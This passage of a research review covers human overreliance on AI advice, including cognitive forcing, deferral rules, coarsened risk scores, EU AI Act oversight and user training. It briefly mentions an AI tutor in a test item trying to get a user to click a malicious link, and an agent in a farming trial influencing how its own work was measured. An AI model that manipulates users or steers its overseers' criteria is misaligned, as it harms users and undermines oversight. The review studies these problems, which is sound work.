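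Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and those whose trust was often low or high contributed most of the relevant cases. Although people were randomly assigned to the groups, the moments of low trust in each may have involved different people and problems, because an argument can change how much someone trusts the AI afterwards.

Simply slowing people down had mixed effects. In the science task, people with high trust showed less inappropriate reliance when they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds before they saw the advice didn't help.

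The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave arguments for or against its own answers. When their trust was low or high, participants made the right decision 67.8% of the time with the adaptive version and 58.4% without it. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

All of this depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI, which Srinivasan and Thomason measured by asking people to rate their trust after every problem. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from what happened during the session, such as how often the AI had been right recently. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings and were poor at identifying when trust was low or high. A doctor is unlikely to rate the software after every patient, and may not learn for months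 whether its diagnosis was right.

High trust may also be justified. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, counter-arguments could lead the user to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a better system would compare people's trust with how well the AI performs.

### Withholding advice from people who overrely

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) observed what participants did instead of asking how they felt. Participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, and each alien was a logic puzzle. The researchers included "probe questions", on which they deliberately gave wrong advice.

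In an experiment with 147 people, the answers to two easy probe questions predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half who overrelied more, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding response times and personality traits didn't improve the prediction.

A second experiment, with 526 people, used two probe questions to decide what help each person would get. Likely overreliers saw the AI's advice immediately when it was certain, and no advice when it was uncertain. The others usually saw the advice immediately, but had to answer easy questions first if the AI was certain. The table shows how far people's scores were above or below the AI's own, in percentage points:

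| Help | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their group | +3 | +5 |
| Chosen for the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Advice always shown immediately | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

The personalised help made overreliers significantly more accurate than any alternative. Differences in the other participants' accuracy could be due to chance, but these participants took about 51 seconds per question with the help designed for them and about 40 with the help designed for overreliers. Across all participants, personalisation brought no significant gain.

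These results are better evidence for withholding uncertain advice than for personalising help. The careful participants did at least as well, and worked faster, when they got the version meant for overreliers. But the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, so this version withheld all the wrong advice. A real AI makes some mistakes with high confidence, and withholding its uncertain answers would also withhold some correct ones.

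Probe questions are also hard to use at work. Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would know if a patient was fake, and that giving them wrong advice about a real patient could cause harm.

### Two possible answers, or a series of smaller tasks

An AI that gives two answers at least makes people choose between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with dividing a problem into smaller tasks, some of which people had to answer themselves. They tested both on 122 questions for which the AI model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant.

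| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Problem split into subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance, and note that participants adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions. People also tended to favour the first answer listed, even when the second was right.

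But seeing wrong suggestions didn't detectably make people less accurate than they were alone. Many of those who followed a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway, since unaided people got fewer than one in five of these questions right. The two gains also have wide margins of error (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13 points), so the difference between them could be partly due to chance.

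Splitting problems into subtasks showed no such asymmetry, because it didn't clearly help whether the AI was right or wrong. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the AI was right and rose by 1.2 when it was wrong, and neither change was significant. The method also left people little to do, since the AI answered about 80% of the subtasks and combined all the answers into a final one. On the questions about deception, the AI's subtasks often left out the issue that mattered. For example, when an AI tutor in one conversation tried to get someone to click a malicious link, the conversation was split into ten subtasks about gardening. The final answer was wrong on every deception question in the test.

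### Second opinions from other people

Disagreement from another person might also make people think again. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw another online worker's judgement of every review.

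When these workers mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 points and underreliance rose by about 6. Accuracy didn't improve, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in underreliance outweighed the fall in overreliance. At these rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. When the workers disagreed with the AI more often, both changes were larger. In another experiment, with 516 people, it made no clear difference whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

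The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. Judging from the workers' rates of agreement with the AI, those who agreed with it most were right about 72% of the time, while the other two groups were right about 52% and 42% of the time, little better than guessing or worse. Participants also hurried, taking a median of 176 seconds for the whole first experiment, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Most can't have read the reviews properly, so the experiment shows how people combine two opinions without checking either.

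In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion, but only about a third of those with the option ever did. Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who had requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI with similar people who hadn't had the option. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 61% in the other group, without a significant increase in underreliance. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could be due to chance.

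This is weak evidence that second opinions work better when people request them than when they appear automatically. People who ask may be more careful to begin with, and matching them on age, education and similar traits can't fully correct for that. Among everyone who could request a second opinion, underreliance rose significantly and overreliance didn't clearly fall. When second opinions often disagreed with the AI, even people who asked for them rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

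### What the extra effort costs

A 30-second wait before every piece of advice would take 50 minutes a day from someone who decides 100 cases. At the rates in the meal experiment, and with an AI that errs in 5% of cases, forcing people to think first would also cause nearly five errors per 100 cases, by making them reject right advice, and prevent only about one. It would be worthwhile only if each error it prevents does at least about five times as much harm as each error it causes. A missed tumour could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, but in many office decisions the two kinds of error are closer in harm.

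Irritation matters because people can often avoid a feature they dislike. They can enter any first answer just to see the AI's, or look at their phone during a delay. If they get used to the interruption, it could take as much time as before without making them think.

Some indirect evidence supports this kind of habituation. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, counter-arguments helped less when the AI gave them on every problem, and the researchers suggest that people may have read them less closely. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that the help people saw in the first few minutes affected how they used the AI later. Careful participants who got a random mix of help throughout accepted about 18% of wrong advice in the second half of the session, while those who switched to personalised help after about six minutes accepted 41%. The mix may have taught people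 to check the advice.

None of these experiments followed people through weeks of real work. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, the alien puzzles took 20, and most people finished the film reviews in just over three minutes. Sessions this short could overstate the benefit if people eventually learn to ignore the interruption. They could also understate it, because answering first keeps people practising, and any protection against losing skills would take much longer to appear. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign staff to work with or without forcing for several months, and test them now and then without the AI.

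## Can rules fixed in advance limit overreliance?

Cognitive forcing acts when a person faces the AI's advice. Policy anchoring here means tying decisions to rules that an organisation fixes before anyone sees the AI's advice on a case, such as which facts should count, how confident the AI must be before anyone acts on its answer, or which cases a person should decide. The term has no settled meaning in research on reliance, where researchers study such rules under names like automation, deferral and information design. These rules have improved decisions in experiments, but mostly by stopping people from rejecting good advice.

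### Anchoring a model instead of a decision

In machine learning, a "policy" is the model's own behaviour, meaning the probability it gives to each possible response. Developers who train a language model by rewarding good answers often penalise it for moving away from an earlier version, the reference policy. Training then maximises:

Expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards always answering A. With β = 1, the model scores best by answering A only about 73% of the time, because answering A more often would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

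Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that the penalty holds a model back even when the model is becoming confident in correct answers. Their method pulls the model back only after an error, towards the few next words to which the reference model gave the highest probability. On mathematics benchmarks, it outperformed training with the usual penalty by up to 6% on first attempts.

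These tests involved no users, so they don't show whether anchoring a model changes how people rely on it. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference even if the reference is a poor one, so a model anchored to an overconfident reference will probably be overconfident too.

### Writing the criteria down first

A bank might tell its officers to approve a loan if repayments would take less than a third of the applicant's income and the applicant has held a job for at least a year. An officer checks both conditions before opening the AI's recommendation. If the AI then recommends refusal, the officer can look for something specific that the criteria leave out, such as an earlier default. Because the same criteria apply to every applicant, a supervisor can check whether officers drop them whenever the AI disagrees.

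In the farming trial with Claude Code, a written definition of productivity from the board would have settled how to measure it before the agent could influence the choice. But criteria that people can revise during the work may give little protection, since an analyst who had written a plan still let the agent change it.

A direct test would give written criteria to some people and not to others, then show both groups the same advice. An experiment by the European Commission's research centre comes close but doesn't make this comparison. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Participants first rated the importance of gender, age, nationality, education,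 income and interview score, said which type of applicant they favoured on each, and saw a table of their answers. They then judged 12 pairs, with or without an AI.

Participants' stated preferences on gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. Stating these preferences may have anchored their decisions, or it may have made no difference. The results can't show which, because every group stated them.

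The criteria themselves can be bad. In this experiment, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to favour their own nationality. Writing such preferences down lets a supervisor see and remove them, but a bank that adopted them without review would be applying personal prejudices as policy.

Even good criteria make decisions less flexible. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a dilemma for judges, social workers and other officials who apply public policy to individuals. They are supposed to follow rules so that everyone is treated equally, but also to use discretion to respond to each person's circumstances, and stricter rules leave less room for discretion. A strict income rule protects applicants from an officer who defers to a faulty AI, but it also turns away someone whose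 income fell for a month because of an illness.

### Letting the AI decide where it does better

An organisation can instead fix in advance who decides which cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derive a simple rule for yes/no questions. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and its probabilities are calibrated. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" otherwise, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person is right after seeing *x*. The AI should then decide alone whenever:

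max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

The comparison is between automation and a person who has seen the AI's assessment, because seeing it changes what people believe and how hard they work. Automation can raise accuracy only because people make mistakes when combining the AI's assessment with their own knowledge. Someone who always combined them correctly would never do worse than the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V*(*x*) by having 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The assessments came from GPT-4o, an older model, with no internet access.

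Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, which is equivalent to a guess, participants did better than the AI and were right 62% of the time. But they did worse than the AI when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the probability at 100% than when it put it at 50%.

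The rule therefore gave the AI the statements it was confident about and left the middle range to people. A second stage, covering 80,000 judgements by new participants, compared it with four other arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
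| AI decides when confident, people the rest | No AI assessment | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Automating the statements on which the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

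Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal statistical method could do with both the AI's assessments and people's own probability estimates. It reached 75.3%, barely more than the rule, so combining people's estimates with the AI's by formula would have added little.

The participants' main error was underreliance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Their reduced effort did little harm by comparison. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people update their beliefs, such as that everyone combines information in the same way.

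When the rule automates a statement, no one checks the AI's answer, so every error it makes becomes the final decision. On the remaining statements, people can work without seeing the AI's assessment, so they can't follow wrong advice, and withholding it had almost no downside here. Hiding uncertain advice also worked well for the participants who overrelied in the experiment with alien puzzles.

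The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for trivia but not for decisions about cancer. Its thresholds are also specific to this AI and these people. A stronger model with web access would probably be confident and correct about many more statements, leaving fewer for people to judge.

### Algorithms that learn which cases to hand over

Agarwal and colleagues chose their thresholds after measuring how people perform. Algorithms for "learning to defer" work out automatically how to divide cases between the AI and people, usually from records of past human decisions. A component called the router sends each case to the AI or to a person, whichever it predicts will do better. Developers can train the router and the AI together, so that the AI specialises in cases people find difficult.

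An invented example shows why this can beat using the most accurate AI. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are routine and 40 unusual:

| | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | All cases, alone | With the person taking unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% | 90% | 78% | – |
| General AI | 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Specialised AI | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |

The specialised AI is worse than the general one if it works alone, but the person covers its weakness.

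Most of these algorithms need the right answer for every past case, which many records lack. A bank knows whether a customer repaid a loan at 12% interest, but not whether the same customer would have repaid at 9%. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* presents a deferral method that works with such records and can also send cases to different people according to their strengths. In tests with real and simulated human decisions, the combined system outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

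Many deferral methods assume that people will perform on the cases they receive as they did in the past. Agarwal and colleagues found that this assumption can mislead. For statements the AI considered likely false, data from people working without AI predicted an accuracy of 61%, but people who saw the AI's assessment reached 73%. For statements it considered likely true, the predicted accuracy was 74% and the actual accuracy was 78%. A designer using the unaided figures would underestimate how accurate people can be with advice.

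Deferral also deprives people of the routine practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed, because they receive only the cases the AI can't handle. Their accuracy on these difficult cases could then fall below the level assumed in the router's design.

### Showing less of the AI's score

When a person must make the final decision, an organisation can still set in advance how much of the AI's output that person sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or denied one that the borrower didn't.

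An AI estimated the probability of repayment. Depending on the condition, specialists saw no AI output, the exact probability, or only whether it was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theoretically recommended threshold was 50%, above which someone who knew only the AI's estimate should approve the loan. The other two thresholds were included to test whether any simplification would be enough.

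Specialists were most accurate when they saw only whether the probability was above 50%. Their accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the exact probability and 6 points higher than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact probability.

Withholding information can improve decisions when people don't use it well. Suppose a loan officer believes an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, an AI estimates 55%, and the AI's estimate already accounts for everything the officer knows about the applicant. The right decision is to approve, but an officer who averages the two figures gets 42.5% and refuses. If the officer is told only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and that such estimates average 75%, the same averaging gives 52.5% and the officer approves.

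The same message can also do harm. If the officer starts at 10% and the AI's estimate is 95%, averaging the exact figures gives 52.5% and leads to approval. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the result is 42.5%, and the officer wrongly refuses. A single threshold improves decisions overall if borderline scores are common enough for their gains to outweigh the losses from strong scores like this one.

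The threshold should also reflect what errors cost. If a repaid loan earns *G* and a default loses *L*, approving is worthwhile when the probability of repayment exceeds *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 80%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's 50% threshold fits their experiment because both kinds of error cost the specialist the same amount.

The result is weaker evidence about overreliance than it may seem. The applications in this experiment contained no useful information that the AI's estimate didn't already reflect, so specialists would have done best by following the AI every time, and any interface that made them follow it more often was bound to help. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to ideal decisions, so specialists still fell about 6 points short of what they would have achieved by always following the AI.

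When people do know something the AI doesn't, simplifying its output may not help. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants were 72.3% accurate when they saw the exact probability and 72.5% accurate when they saw one of three levels. The simpler display did no detectable harm either, which matters because people may prefer it. Given the choice, over half of the loan specialists picked a yes/no signal or no AI at all over the exact probability.

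The same threshold also doesn't suit every specialist. Men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women did, although both groups were similarly accurate without it. Less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from a statistical model that choosing a threshold for each specialist based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average.

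### A human overseer by law

Legislators have mostly fixed a different rule, requiring that a person be able to supervise the AI. The EU's AI Act imposes this on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or too readily, which the law calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

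These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. The bias arises in the office or hospital that uses the system, where the employer is responsible for workload and training. A violation would also be hard to prove, because a court would need to know the right decision to show that an overseer relied too much on an AI, and for many decisions nobody knows what that is. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards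 that accompany the law to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and employers accountable.

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on whether making people aware of an AI's bias stops them from relying on it too much. One group worked with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and another with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it just as readily as the first group followed the fair one.

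Without AI advice, participants favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Yet they followed neither AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore rejected much advice that would have helped them, but their choices still reflected some of the AI's bias. Telling them to rely on the AI less might have reduced the discrimination but made their choices less accurate.

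The participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, which gave them a financial reason to follow the generic AI. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI. Such guidelines would be a form of policy anchoring, but this experiment didn't test any.

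Green had already argued that laws of this kind rest on a false assumption. A survey of 41 policies on government algorithms found that they restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, call for human discretion, or require "meaningful" human involvement. Officials can satisfy restrictions on solely automated decisions by approving whatever the algorithm recommends. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. London police believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

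To make human oversight meaningful, some official guidance classifies a decision as automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. This could force people into underreliance, because someone reviewing a very accurate AI can look independent only by rejecting correct recommendations.

Green's second objection is that a human overseer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because judges could override it. The court also said that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless unless it affects sentences, and that if it does, it needs a stronger safeguard than a judge's discretion. Frontline officials may also take the blame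 when a system that senior managers chose goes wrong.

Human oversight sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the law students who reviewed debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But the evidence suggests that a law shouldn't assume oversight will succeed. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. The decisive check would then take place before adoption, when nobody has yet seen the AI's advice, rather than in each individual case.

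### When the data change but the rule doesn't

A rule that divides cases by the AI's confidence depends on that confidence being accurate. Suppose a bank automates all cases in which its AI is 80% confident, because the AI is right in 80% of them and officers who see its advice are right in 75%. Then the economy changes, and the AI is right in only 60% of such cases, while officers would be right in 70%. Automating these cases used to raise accuracy by 5 percentage points and now lowers it by 10. The AI still reports 80% confidence, so the bank keeps automating them, and the officers, who are the only people who could have noticed the change, don't see them.

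Simplified scores have a similar weakness. An officer who sees only "above 50%" is less likely to notice that all the probabilities have risen since last year than one who sees the exact figures. Written criteria don't depend on the model, so they keep working when it fails, but they can go out of date too. A minimum income set before a period of high inflation will let through applicants it was meant to exclude.

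Deferral algorithms can fail on unfamiliar cases, where they are most needed, because the router learned from the same past data as the AI and may not detect that a case is new. Adding a detector that hands unfamiliar cases to people helps only if people do better on them than the AI, which they did not in the experiment with short biographies.

Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI if the data change slowly. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect organisations to recalculate their thresholds as models and users change. Both kinds of update require fresh cases with known answers, including some that the AI would normally decide alone. The bank could regularly check the outcomes of 50 automated decisions chosen at random and review the rule whenever it found at least 16 errors. Each check would have about a 90% chance of catching a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, and about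 a 3% chance of raising a false alarm if accuracy were still 80%.

Those outcomes may take a year or more to arrive, because borrowers need time to repay or default. The bank also sees repayment only on loans it granted, so to check the AI's refusals, it would have to approve a few applicants the AI would refuse. Until the outcomes arrive, the bank may have to suspend the rule when applicants start to look different from those in its records, without knowing whether the AI has become less accurate.

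## Can people be trained to rely on AI well?

Following AI advice makes sense when the AI is more likely to be right than the person. People could judge this better by learning how AI fails in general, where a particular system fails, or how good their own judgement is. They could also get better at doing the task without AI. The most promising result comes from teaching people which kinds of case a particular system gets wrong, but the same method made no difference in a second task.

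### More suspicion or better discrimination

Training can reduce overreliance just by making people more suspicious of AI. In the earlier 100-case example, the person accepts 75% of the AI's corrections and keeps 50% of the right answers that the AI contradicts, which gives 81 right decisions. If a course on AI's failings lowered the first rate to 50% and raised the second to 75%, the expected total would drop to 56 + 12 + 10.5 = 78.5. If it raised the second rate to 75% without changing the first, the total would rise to 84.5.

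*Beyond AI advice* models this more generally. Rejecting more advice helps when the AI is less accurate than the person and hurts when the AI is much more accurate. Being better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice raises accuracy in either case.

### Lessons about AI in general

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised judging answers and rewriting prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

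| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group rejected more bad prompts without clearly rejecting more good ones. It seems to have been better at telling the two apart, although the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. The group also scored modestly higher on the problems. But the timetable determined which classes attended, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Lu and colleagues note that earlier AI-literacy lessons had worked only for people with certain characteristics.

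Even much longer training leaves doctors vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

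All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again gave AI-trained doctors wrong recommendations in three of six cases. Half of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that doctors who have been taught that language models make mistakes still benefit from help identifying which recommendations are wrong, which a general course can't provide.

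### Debugging an AI

In *To Err Is AI!*, He and colleagues had people look for an AI's mistakes. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the ten words that most influenced its verdict. Between two rounds of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight other reviews. They adjusted highlights that seemed wrong, decided whether the AI's verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers hoped the exercise would show participants that neither the verdicts nor the highlights were always reliable.

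The exercise didn't work:

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, participants accepted correct advice less often but did not keep their own correct answers any more often. The sum of these two rates fell from 102% to 91%, so there is no sign that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Accuracy also fell, and this was the only one of these changes that was statistically significant. Fatigue may explain part of the drop in accuracy, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

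The exercise may have given people too low an opinion of the AI, because the AI was wrong on half of the debugging tasks but only a fifth of the others. It also warned people against overestimating the AI's accuracy, but participants across all groups underestimated it, guessing that the AI had been right on about 5.8 of every 10 reviews when the true figure was 8.

### Learning where a system fails

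Training can instead point out the specific kinds of case where people should follow or ignore the AI. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the preparation of such lessons:

1. An algorithm compares records of people's decisions with the AI's answers. It looks for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little.
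2. A language model describes each group in words. It then refines the description using cases that fit the words but lie outside the group, and cases in the group that fit poorly.
3. A new user tries a case from the group, sees the AI's answer, and finds out whether each of them was right.
4. The user then reads the description, the accuracy of people and AI on such cases, and advice on whether to follow the AI there. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

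For example, the language model first described one group of road photos as highways at night. After comparing them with a busy city street at night, it added that the highways were uncongested.

The researchers tested the lessons on people who had to say whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each judged 20 photos.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
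| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after practice cases with feedback | 80.4% |
| People with AI, after the full lessons | 82.6% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points. They also made people choose the AI's answer more often, 25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%, so the gain didn't come from general suspicion of the AI. Lessons with practice and feedback but no descriptions brought no significant gain. However, the two kinds of lesson differed by about 2 points, which could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the descriptions helped.

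Some other evidence suggests that descriptions help. In an earlier study by the same group, people had to work out for themselves where an AI failed. Only half described the pattern accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

The lessons had no effect in a second task, where people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was far more accurate than people alone (72.9% against 52.8%) and its explanations often already included statements of uncertainty.

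### Knowing one's own ability

Someone who knows where an AI fails can still make the wrong choice about whether to use it if they misjudge their own ability. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 participants to consider 12 people each and decide whether to estimate each person's income themselves or delegate the task to an AI. Participants rated their own ability and the AI's before they started, and again for every case. Some saw charts of the AI's accuracy by age, occupation and other features, some saw how income varied with those features, some saw both, and some saw neither. No participants were told whether their decisions were right.

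People's general beliefs carried over to individual cases. Those without charts rated the AI about 10 points higher on individual cases than they had beforehand, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". The gap remained significant in every group except the one that saw only the AI's accuracy. "Optimism" may be the wrong word, though, because the ratings don't suggest that people overestimated the AI. It had been right in 77% of test cases, while the groups' average ratings of it on individual cases ranged from 68% to 75%. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the ratings measured how suitable people thought the AI was.

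The charts changed which cases people delegated but didn't detectably improve the results. Overconfidence seems to have been a bigger problem. When people rated their ability on a case above their usual level, they tended to keep the case instead of delegating it, and the results were worse.

Feedback about their own judgement may help people rely on AI well. Spitzer and Holstein describe a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately after seeing how their past confidence compared with their accuracy.

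The AI that people train with can also affect how they judge themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared 300 people's judgements before and after they saw an AI's output. A hundred saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, another hundred saw the same AI's probabilities after recalibration, and the rest saw only its yes/no classifications. The overly cautious AI improved people's own calibration, perhaps because its caution offset their overconfidence. An AI that is good for training people's self-assessment may therefore not be the best one to advise them.

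### What people can learn from outcomes

At work, people often don't find out whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

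When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference, so participants couldn't tell which model was right just by talking to it.

People relied heavily on the model from the start, so feedback worked mainly by reducing their trust in a model that gave bad advice. It also taught them more about how reliable the model was overall than about which of its answers were right. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a model that had been right four times could still persuade people of a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. Across the experiments, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one, unless participants had already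 been very confident in their own answer.

When an AI is mostly reliable, people take much longer to learn from experience where it fails. Suppose an AI is wrong in 40% of cases of one kind, and these make up a tenth of someone's work. In 20 cases, the person would see about two of that kind, and the AI would have a 36% chance of getting both right. Lessons like those of Mozannar and colleagues speed up this learning by selecting informative cases from past records. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnoses it already knows.

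### Practising without AI

Getting better at the task improves decisions even if people treat AI advice as before. If the person in the 100-case example went from 70% to 80% accuracy when working alone, the number of correct decisions would rise from 81 to 84 (64 + 12 + 8). In Bauer and colleagues' investment experiment, people who had practised without a model later chose correctly more often than those who had just lost access to one.

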